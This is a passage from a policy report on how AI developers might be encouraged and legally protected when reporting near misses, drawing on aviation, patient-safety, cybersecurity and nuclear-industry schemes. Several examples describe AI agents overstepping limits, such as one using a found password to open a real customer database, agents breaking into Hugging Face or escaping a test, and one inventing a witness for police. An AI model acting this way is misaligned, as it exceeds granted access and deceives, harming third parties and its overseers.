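- The regulator will not penalise the reporter for the event.
- Nobody can use the report as evidence in court.
- Journalists, rivals and others cannot obtain the report under public-records law.
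- An employer cannot dismiss or otherwise punish the person who sent it.

A reporter can have one of these protections without the others. An agency that has promised not to fine a company may still have to give the company's report to a judge, and a law that keeps a report out of court may not protect the employee who wrote it.

Companies and individuals also need different promises. An AI company mainly fears fines and lawsuits, while its engineers can lose their jobs and sometimes a great deal of money. Pilots can't fly without an FAA certificate, so the FAA could offer them protection from the penalty they feared most. No AI regulator could offer engineers anything as valuable, because engineers have no licence for it to suspend.

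### The terms for pilots

The current terms for ASRS reporters are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular that replaced earlier versions. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
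- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation during the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have done.

Accascina, the pilot who flew through a corner of restricted airspace, thought the controller had cleared him to enter, so his mistake was inadvertent. If he had done so on purpose to save fuel, filing a report would not have spared him a penalty. The stamped strip from NASA proves that he filed, and he alone decides whether to reveal that.

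Even when the penalty is waived, the finding counts as a prior violation, so a pilot who uses the waiver once normally cannot use it again for five years. Reports that never lead to a finding don't affect this limit, and a pilot can file any number of them.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports that would identify anyone. The agency can still open a case on other evidence, such as a controller's account of the same flight, but the waiver then limits the pilot's penalty.

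Neither promise binds anyone except the FAA. A court hearing a passenger's lawsuit can ignore both, and so can an airline that wants to discipline a pilot. In practice, pilots rely on NASA deleting their names. The waiver is also only a policy, and the circular says its contents do not have the force of law. Pilots trust it because the FAA has honoured a version of it for 50 years. A new AI agency would have no such record, so it would probably need a statute to earn the same trust.

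### What the FAA offers companies

Airlines get protection on different terms. According to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009), the FAA created its voluntary disclosure programme to persuade airlines and other certified businesses to report violations before inspectors found them. The FAA forgoes the fine if the airline reports promptly, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting fix that satisfies the agency. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have revealed a lack of competence.

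A pilot who files a report with NASA has no further obligations, whereas an airline has to identify itself to the enforcement agency and fix the problem. The division between individuals and companies is not strict, because a federal appeals court has supported an individual who claimed protection under the company programme. Still, it would be a mistake to give a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars the terms designed for an individual pilot's error, such as mishearing a radio call.

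Airline employees can also report through the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), known as ASAP, which aims to find precursors to accidents. Representatives of the FAA, the employer and usually the union review each report together. The employer signs the agreement that sets up the programme, so it can promise to limit its own discipline, which NASA cannot promise for it. An order in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) also protects information the agency receives through the programme against public disclosure.

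These protections don't guarantee that a report stays secret in a lawsuit. After an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for pilots' ASAP reports. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky declined to recognise such a privilege after a Comair crash at Lexington. A pilot's report could therefore be protected from the regulator, the employer and the press, and still reach crash victims' lawyers.

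### The privilege for patient-safety work

Congress dealt with that problem for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports and analyses of its mistakes to a patient safety organisation, a body of experts that meets federal requirements. This material, called "patient safety work product", is privileged, so in most cases lawyers cannot demand it or use it in court. It is also exempt from disclosure under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the government can fine people who leak it.

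The Act also protects individuals. A hospital may not dismiss or demote an employee for reporting in good faith to the organisation, or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on. But the Act does not waive penalties for the mistake itself, so a regulator who learns about the mistake from another source can still act.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two drug labels look alike. The dose and time are in the patient's chart, which a lawyer can obtain in the usual way. The nurse's explanation to the patient safety organisation is privileged, including her admission that she had stopped double-checking labels on busy nights, but the lawyer can still question her under oath about what she did. Under the Act, original medical records and other information kept separately do not become privileged just because the hospital sends copies to the organisation.

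The protection has an exception for some criminal cases. A judge may examine the material in private and release it if it contains evidence of a crime that is important to the case and not reasonably available elsewhere.

Reports are harder to protect when another law requires them. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold records of harmful incidents that state law required them to keep. A compulsory near-miss law for AI could have the same problem, so it would have to state explicitly that the reports are privileged.

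ECRI, which takes reports of AI problems in health care, also runs a patient safety organisation. A hospital that reports an AI system's mistake through that organisation may therefore already have the privilege. The system's developer would not have it, because the Act covers health care providers.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn the government or one another about attacks. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the method an intruder used to get past a security control, and "defensive measures" against them. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment of commercial information among its protections. The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015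 Reauthorized Through September 2026* also lists an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act and limits on liability related to sharing. Sharing a document does not waive a company's legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

The limit on liability covers sharing a warning but not the security failure behind it. If a hotel chain follows the law's rules when it tells competitors how an intruder got into its booking system, nobody can sue it for sharing that information. But guests whose details the intruder stole can still sue the chain over poor security. The antitrust exemption similarly allows the hotels to exchange the warning but not to agree on room prices.

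The law has had four expiry dates: 30 September 2025, 30 January 2026, 30 September 2026 and 11 December 2026. Congress let it lapse during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and again for a few days before President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February 2026. The December deadline still stood on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

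Industry groups want the protections extended through 2035 and hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). That bill was unfinished in mid-November and faced an uncertain future (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

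The lapses provide some evidence that legal protection affects what companies share. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs recalls in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until they knew the protections were back. This is one practitioner's account, and he doesn't say how many organisations stopped. But if lawyers stopped companies from sharing warnings about criminals, they would probably be at least as cautious about reports on a company's own AI agent.

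The law also suits some AI near misses better than others. If an agent used a stolen password to enter another company's system, the technique might well count as a threat indicator. If an agent invented a witness to a murder, the incident would involve no such technique, and the developer would probably get no protection for reporting it. A statute for AI near misses could borrow the 2015 protections, but it would need to define the protected information by what the model did, whether or not computer security was involved. It would also need to avoid expiring every few months.

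### What AI employees have now

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who raise concerns, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the frontier AI law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the employee each month what they have done in response.

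An engineer who builds a model's shopping tools and notices a near miss might therefore have no protection under SB 53. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports also omits Cal OES, although that office takes the state's incident reports. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, but a near miss often breaks no law.

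The EU protects a wider group, which includes contractors and former staff as well as employees. Its general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If an employer punishes someone who has reported, the employer must prove it had another reason. The AI Office has had a confidential channel for such reports since November 2025. Still, the reporter must have reasonable grounds to think the information concerns a breach of EU law. An engineer could report that a developer had ignored its duty to reduce serious risks, but a single close call might not be a breach.

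*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 open letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

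The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly close this gap. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees and independent contractors who raised a concern in good faith would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill covers failures to respond properly to a substantial danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

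Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial summary. A company could not make employees sign these rights away. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that Senator Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it was still pending in November.

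In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find that the bill could fail to protect some of the best-placed witnesses, including evaluators under contract to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The paper shares three authors with the article on the open letter, so the two are not independent assessments. Even so, the gap for evaluators matters because outside firms were running several of the tests that went wrong in 2026.

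### Safe harbours for companies and researchers

A whistleblower law helps an employee whose company wants to stay silent, but it gives the company itself no reason to report. The safe harbours that GovAI wants to pilot are aimed at companies. A pilot seems sensible because nobody knows how much protection developers would need before they reported more. For example, a regulator could spend two years waiving penalties for near misses reported within ten days, then use audits to check whether developers had become more open or had reported only the least embarrassing events.

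Representative Moran's bill would give developers a form of safe harbour, since courts and regulators generally could not use their reports against them. A newer House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside CISA to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no enforcement powers and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. But most near misses would never reach the board, because it would look into major incidents and a majority of its members would have to vote to open each investigation.

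Robusto would keep reports to the proposed national hub confidential and separately guarantee that employees who report to it are protected from retaliation. This is better than relying on a single guarantee, because an engineer and her employer may both need protection, sometimes from each other.

Outside researchers may have to break a developer's terms of use to find a flaw, and the developer can respond by closing their accounts or suing them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to do either to researchers who work in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Developers can make this promise without new legislation, but it would not bind prosecutors. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. That policy reassures researchers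 who test whether an agent leaks passwords, but less clearly those who test whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

### One near miss under each set of rules

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer in California sees in the logs that an agent told to work on a test copy of a customer database found a password in a file and opened the real database. It did not read or change any customer's record, and nobody outside the company could have noticed. The engineer had left the password in the file herself. She wants other developers to hear about the incident, but her manager wants to fix the file and say nothing.

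The company has no duty to report this to California, since nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody. The federal guidance of October 2026 would probably class it as a control incident and invite a voluntary report. But a plaintiff might later be able to obtain that report, so the company is currently safer not filing one.

The engineer is less protected. If she writes to a federal agency without permission, SB 53 protects her only if managing such risks is part of her job and she reasonably believes that the event reveals a catastrophic danger or a breach of the frontier AI law. One opened database is unlikely to support that belief. The company could dismiss her for disclosing confidential information and cite the password as a further reason.

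The table shows who would get each protection if the rules, or a version of them for AI, applied to this event.

| Rules | No penalty from the regulator | No use in court | No public-records release | No retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Neither | Neither | Unclear, as the event is not reportable | Engineer, only if she meets the conditions |
| EU rules | Neither | Neither | Partly, through officials' duties of confidentiality | Engineer, if she has grounds to suspect a breach |
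| Federal whistleblower bill | Neither | Neither | Neither | Engineer, if the company fails to respond to a substantial danger |
| AI version of ASRS | Engineer | Neither | Both, if staff can hide the source | Neither |
| AI version of ASAP | Engineer | Uncertain | Both | Engineer, under the company's agreement |
| AI version of the Patient Safety Act | Neither | Both | Both | Engineer |
| 2015 cybersecurity law, if the information qualifies | Company, for most uses of what it shares | Only against lawsuits over the sharing | Company | Neither |

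A direct copy of ASRS would give reporters little protection. It would waive a regulator's penalties, but no regulator can penalise the engineer, and it would not protect her from her employer. Her company would get no waiver. The Patient Safety Act is a better starting point because it keeps the report out of court and protects the person who wrote it. A company programme like the FAA's could then waive fines for developers that repair the fault.

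Under the federal whistleblower bill, an engineer whose company promptly changed the password and checked its other files would have little to report, because the company had responded to the danger. The bill would be more useful to her if the company ignored a serious fault. That is reasonable for a whistleblower law, but a near-miss system depends on routine reports, which the bill could not supply.

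### Would immunity excuse carelessness?

Flores wrote in a comment on CircleID that offering AI companies the immunity pilots have would be a "hard sell" to lawmakers and voters, especially after the summer's disclosures. Many people would reasonably object to a rule that let a developer escape the consequences of a reckless test by filing a report.

The ASRS terms exclude deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. If an AI scheme used similar exclusions, the Hugging Face breach would get no waiver, because it did real damage. But it is harder to judge whether a violation was inadvertent when a company commits it than when a pilot does. OpenAI's on-call staff considered an alert in June and advised that the test did not need to stop. Their advice was deliberate, although they presumably did not intend a break-in. A regulator would need a separate standard for recklessness, such as whether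 the developer had ignored a known fault or skipped a check that its own rules required.

The five-year condition would also work badly if lawmakers copied it unchanged. A pilot may never have a second violation, but a developer running millions of tests could have several in a year. After the first finding, it would lose the waiver for five years and have little reason to report anything else. A better rule would withdraw protection when a fault recurs because the developer failed to fix it. The FAA's company programme takes a similar approach by making the repair a condition of protection.

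The objection is harder to answer when it concerns victims. A near miss injures nobody who could sue, but the same fault may hurt somebody later. Suppose a hospital's triage system nearly misses a heart attack in March, the developer files a protected report, and in June the system misses another one and the patient dies. The March report could show the family that the developer had known about the fault for three months. Keeping it out of court might deprive them of their best evidence of negligence.

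Supporters of protection reply that the privilege should cover the report but not the underlying facts. The family could still demand the system's March output, the nurse's correction in the patient's chart, the developer's internal messages and the record of any software change. They could also question the engineers under oath about when they learned of the fault. They could not use the engineer's later account to the reporting body, in which she admitted that she had suspected the problem since January. But she might never have written that account without the privilege, so the family might not have had it anyway.

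United States law makes a similar distinction for air crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report can't be used in lawsuits over damages, but investigators' factual findings can be available to the parties. Families who sue can therefore use the physical evidence and flight data, but not the board's opinion about the cause.

This reply works only if records of the facts still exist. A hospital must keep a patient's chart, but an AI developer may have deleted its logs by the time anyone asks for them. If the only detailed account of the March event is in the privileged report, the family's right to the underlying facts gives them very little. Protection should therefore depend on the developer preserving the original logs and instructions from the day it discovers the event. If the developer deletes them, a court should be able to order the report disclosed.

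Companies would also be tempted to send ordinary business records through the protected channel and claim that all of them were privileged. The Patient Safety Act is meant to prevent this by excluding records that exist separately, but hospitals and patients have still fought in court over which records are excluded. An AI law could reduce such disputes by listing what is never privileged, including an agent's logs, its prompts and permissions, and messages that staff wrote before anyone decided to file a report. It could also state that a protected report does not replace any duty to warn the people affected. In the database example, such a law would protect the engineer's explanation of why she left the password in the file, but not the log showing that the agent used it.

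## Whether competing developers would share near misses

Legal protection would make it less risky for a developer to report a near miss, but the developer might still prefer to read its rivals' reports without sharing its own. Most of the benefit of a report goes to competitors, who can fix the same fault before it hurts anybody, while the company that wrote it bears the burden of reporting.

A developer could reasonably refuse to disclose its near misses publicly but agree to share them privately with competitors. A public statement also reaches competitors, but it exposes the developer to customers, journalists and lawyers, and doesn't entitle it to anything in return. A private exchange carries less of that risk and lets members demand reports from one another.

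### A model with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have one near miss every three months that the other could learn from. In this invented example, reading the other's report saves a developer $6 million in expected losses, and writing a report costs $4 million in legal risk, staff time and lost secrets. The table gives each developer's result in millions of dollars, with A's first.

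| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| A stays silent | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both report than if neither does, but each saves $4 million by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither reports.

Repeated exchanges can change the result. Suppose each exchange has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and B will permanently stop sharing if it catches A hiding a near miss. Future exchanges are then worth $18 million to A. Staying silent saves A $4 million now but risks the $18 million, so reporting is worth more to A if B has more than about a 22 per cent chance of detecting the omission. That is hard to achieve because a developer that hides a near miss looks exactly like one that had none.

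Lower exposure alone would not make reporting worthwhile for A. If confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of a report from $4 million to $1 million, A would still save $1 million by staying silent. But the lower cost makes repeated dealing a much stronger incentive to report. With future exchanges worth $45 million at stake, about a 2 per cent chance that B would notice A's silence is enough to make reporting worthwhile.

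A shared fear of regulation can make reporting worthwhile even in a single exchange. Suppose a serious accident at either developer would lead to new rules costing each of them $100 million, and reading a report makes a company five percentage points less likely to have such an accident. A's report to B then saves A $5 million in expected regulatory costs. The same fear would discourage A from reporting if it thought the report might leak and lead to the new rules even without an accident.

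Developers have a financial reason to report near misses if the penalty for silence is large enough and likely enough to be imposed. A $10 million penalty with a 50 per cent chance of discovery has an expected cost of $5 million, which is more than the cost of reporting.

| Change to the model | What A gains by reporting instead of staying silent |
|---|---|
| None | −$4 million |
| Repeated dealing | −$4 million now, but A avoids the risk of losing $18 million later |
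| Lower exposure | −$1 million |
| Shared fear of regulation | $1 million |
| Penalty for silence | $1 million |

With eight developers, each report would help seven others, so the total benefit of sharing would be far larger. But the developer that shared a report would still bear the whole burden of doing so, and the others would find it harder to tell who was withholding reports.

### Economic research on rivals

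Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, studied a similar problem in computer security. In their model, two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. With slightly simplified notation, the change in demand for firm 1's product is:

D₁ = t₁ − k·t₂ + d·t₂·s₂ − g₁(s₁, s₂)

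- *t₁* and *t₂* are the firms' investments in security. Firm 1's own investment attracts customers, while a fraction *k* of firm 2's investment draws them away.
- *s₁* and *s₂* are the shares of their security information that the firms disclose, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.
- *d* measures how much more confident customers are in firm 1 because it can learn from firm 2.
- *g₁* is the business firm 1 loses if what it shared leaks out. It rises as firm 1 shares more and falls as firm 2 does.

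If *d* is positive, the firms do some sharing, and each shares more when the other does. Larger firms share more. The firms also share more if one joins the exchange and commits before the other does. But they never share everything, because the risk of leaks eventually outweighs the benefit. To get the amount of sharing that is best for society, a government would have to offer further incentives.

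Gal-Or and Ghose also found that sharing is more valuable to firms when customers can easily switch between their products. This seems to favour sharing among AI developers, since many companies can change from one model to another. But firms with similar products tend to undercut one another, and in Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model sharing reduces that price competition. Some of the benefit to the firms therefore comes from higher prices for their customers.

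If *d* is negative, the model predicts no sharing. For AI near misses, *d* could easily be negative. A hospital might feel reassured that its supplier was learning from other developers' mistakes, or it might conclude that no AI agent was safe to use with its records. The model is purely theoretical, so it cannot show which reaction is more likely.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) were more pessimistic in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing could benefit everybody. But each firm is tempted to share less than it promised and rely on what the others spend. The gains are unlikely to materialise unless firms have an additional incentive to keep the agreement.

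Gordon and colleagues also assume in their model that a firm neither gains nor loses when its rival suffers a breach, but they acknowledge that a firm would have a further reason to withhold information if it did profit from a rival's breach. AI developers may profit from each other's incidents, since a customer who leaves one developer after an incident has to buy a model from another.

The papers also differ on security spending. Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing encourages firms to invest more, because customers reward them for it. Gordon and colleagues find that firms spend less when they share, and that security can improve or get worse as a result. An AI exchange would need to watch for developers that reduce their own testing because they expect rivals to find the faults.

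### Who contributes to sharing schemes

The best figures come from a free service through which CISA has exchanged technical warnings with companies and other agencies since 2016. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only 2 of 188 participants shared any warnings with CISA through the service in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018, while the rest only received them.

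The inspectors identified the shortage of contributors as the main obstacle to better information. Of the 17 participants they asked, 11 complained that the warnings lacked the context needed to decide what to do. Missing context would be an even bigger problem for AI near misses. A suspicious internet address can be useful by itself, but a report that an agent left its test environment is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know how the test was set up.

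The number of warnings later rose sharply, but the service remained fragile. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) puts the total at more than 10 million in 2024, up from about 1 million in 2023. One private company supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants. Such dependence had already proved risky in 2022, when the total fell from 9.9 million to about 800,000 after one federal agency stopped contributing. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024.

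These companies already had the protections of the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law, so legal protection was clearly not enough to make most of them contribute. Those that didn't contribute were not necessarily being selfish, since some had technical problems or wanted more training, and CISA had no staff working full-time on the service in 2017 and 2018. Many participants were also not competitors. The figures show that companies can join an exchange without contributing to it, but they don't show how eight AI developers would behave.

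Private sharing centres, which many industries have set up for their members, seem to have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that some members "consume more than they contribute" and still keep all the benefits, but it gives no figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* points out that competitors can use a firm's information without sharing any of their own, and that no existing mechanism rewards the firm for providing it.

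A large membership doesn't guarantee much new information either. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people who collected web addresses used by criminals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly repackaged warnings from existing industry sources, but it was more useful on COVID-19, its original subject. Existing systems already contained 58.4 per cent of the addresses on its whole list, but only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19. An exchange that concentrated on AI near misses might similarly be more useful than one that also passed on ordinary security news.

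An organization can read more reports than it files without doing harm. A small hospital may have nothing to report for years, and its patients are safer if it reads other hospitals' reports. A frontier developer's failure to report matters more, because there are so few frontier developers and each runs enough tests to have something to report.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power offers the best evidence that companies can overcome this problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn its other customers. No adequate warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck open on 28 March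 1979. The operators there made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident called on the industry to set and police its own safety standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company operating a commercial reactor in the country joined. An AI exchange could copy two of INPO's practices. INPO collects and analyses reports of problems at plants and sends the lessons to other plants. It also sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant roughly every two years.

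The inspection reports and ratings are confidential, but at private meetings the industry's chief executives have seen how one another's plants performed. An executive whose plant did badly therefore had to face colleagues who knew it. INPO's inspectors may also find near misses that a plant failed to report, because they spend about two weeks watching operators and reading maintenance records.

Utilities also face financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Under federal law, reactor operators must also contribute to compensation if an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. One utility's carelessness can therefore cost the others a great deal of money.

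The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's peer pressure with the power to close a plant. It closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting it to change enough. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's board that management was at fault, and the top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

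Even this system can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor government inspectors had caught the damage while it developed.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
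|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most had local monopolies in INPO's early years | Compete for the same customers and staff |
| Membership | Every commercial operator | The main developers have not joined SAFE, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't include all of them |
| Checks on silence | Regular inspections by peers | No inspections by rivals |
| Shared costs | Mutual insurance and shared liability | No comparable arrangement |
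| Regulator | Can shut a plant | Can fine developers in some places, but no American regulator licenses their models |

Competition is probably the hardest of these to overcome. A utility in Georgia could let an engineer from an Ohio utility into its control room without losing customers, but Anthropic would take a much greater risk by letting an OpenAI engineer read its test logs, which might reveal how it trains its models. Independent inspectors could replace the rival's engineers, but they would know less about running such tests, and their bad ratings might embarrass executives less.

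In both industries, an accident at one company can cause trouble for the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials wanted answers from Anthropic too. A developer that worries about this has a selfish reason to help its rivals prevent accidents.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some frontier developers already have an agreement to share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced it in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum explains in an issue brief that it began by piloting the exchange among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

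- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, including skill at hacking and the ability to act autonomously

The list has no separate category for near misses. A report that agents had left a closed test and reached the internet might fall under capabilities of concern. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would be harder to fit in, because nobody attacked the model and inventing a witness is not a large-scale threat. The list also doesn't clearly cover human mistakes, such as making up a company name that turns out to belong to a real website.

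The Forum members' agreement does not name near misses as something to share. This is odd, because the Forum argues that voluntary sharing is generally a better way to handle near misses and precursor events than mandatory reporting. It warns that a broad reporting law could make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's members also benefit from avoiding a legal duty to report. Their argument would be stronger if the agreement named near misses.

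Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, including improving safeguards, designing tests, finding weaknesses in their own systems and preparing for incidents. These limits should reduce the fear that a rival will use a safety report to build a better product, but they are hard to enforce because an engineer who has read how a competitor's agent works cannot forget it when designing a new one.

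The Forum describes the first year's results as "promising" and says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many reports members sent, how many companies sent them or what anyone changed. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on safety, called it "unclear" how the agreement is implemented and used. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares incident data with other companies. Given CISA's experience, the number of members that contribute would be more informative than the number that signed. The Forum could publish that figure without naming any members.

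It hopes to admit more developers and to explore sharing with governments. It also wants to ensure that taking part in an exchange does not accidentally trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. This safeguard would help companies stay candid about minor events, but lawmakers would have to ensure that a developer could not avoid a legal duty by telling its competitors first.

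In October 2024 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, opened a channel for organisations to exchange anonymised accounts of AI incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security, with a focus on threats to critical infrastructure. That focus would suit warnings about attackers better than developers' accounts of their own mistakes.

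### What rivals learned in 2026

The disclosures of summer 2026 helped competitors, but they were public. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, and any developer could read Irregular's account of its mistake with the invented company name.

These cases show that developers will act on a rival's report. They are weaker evidence that developers would share a near miss nobody else knew about, because the Hugging Face breach was already public and Anthropic's cases involved real victims who had to be told.

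The Forum's agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's staff saw the early warning signs in May, June and early July. Since Anthropic began its review only after the public statement, either no useful warning had reached it through the Forum, or it had not acted on one. OpenAI's staff had not recognised how serious the signs were, so the company may have failed to send a warning even if it was willing to share. An exchange would therefore need to encourage reports of unexplained events, even when the sender isn't sure they matter.

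OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed common standards since July, but they have published no commitment to exchange near misses. They may be sharing more in private. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record, because a confidential exchange that works well can look much the same as one that nobody uses.

### Reports in return for reports

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, designed a scheme that addresses several of these problems. Kolt worked on it at Google DeepMind, one of the developers it would cover. It would explicitly include "near misses" alongside incidents that caused harm, and would work like this:

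1. A developer reports a near miss to government bodies, other participating developers and independent experts.
2. The report describes the dangerous behaviour but leaves out the model's design, training methods, data and computing power. Only governments receive commercially sensitive details of how developers build their models.
3. Where a report could damage the developer's reputation, the versions for competitors and experts leave out its name. Suitable government bodies still receive the name.
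4. Only developers that contribute reports receive other developers' reports.

The last rule is meant to stop companies from reading others' reports without contributing their own. In the two-developer model, A could no longer collect $6 million from B's report while hiding its own, at least if B knew that A had something to hide. But a developer could satisfy a loose version of the rule with one trivial report a year. Strict exclusion could also reduce safety, because the developer that reports least may be the one that most needs the warnings. An exchange should probably send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve its fuller analysis for contributors.

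Kolt and colleagues identify four reasons a developer might hesitate to share near misses: it could expose trade secrets, damage its reputation or create legal liability, and it has no assurance that its competitors will share too. To address the last, they suggest a refundable deposit, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith.

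Suppose a developer deposits $40 million and gets back $10 million a year, and hiding a near miss would save it the $4 million cost of reporting. If it would lose one instalment if caught, hiding pays unless the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent. If it would lose the whole deposit, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. A deposit can therefore make up for fairly weak detection, but some chance of detection is still needed. If the forfeited money went to the other members, they would have a reason to accuse one another of bad faith.

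The proposal doesn't set an amount or say who would judge good faith. A developer could honestly overlook a near miss among millions of test records, or find one and claim to have overlooked it. To tell the difference, the judge would need access to the records and an agreed standard for how hard members must look. Developers would also have to pay the deposit before anyone had shown that the exchange was useful, so a small trial deposit might be more realistic at first.

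Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulation could go further than a voluntary scheme, with a safe harbour for participants, penalties for false reports and independent auditors. Like Arnold and Llerena, they warn that a legal duty might lead some developers to test less thoroughly.

Hiding a report's source from competitors is hard with so few frontier developers, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A rival may recognise a developer from the tests it runs. Members could instead accept that they will know who sent each report and agree not to use the reports in marketing or lobbying. Nuclear executives knew whose plant had performed badly, and this helped make INPO effective.

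### Antitrust law

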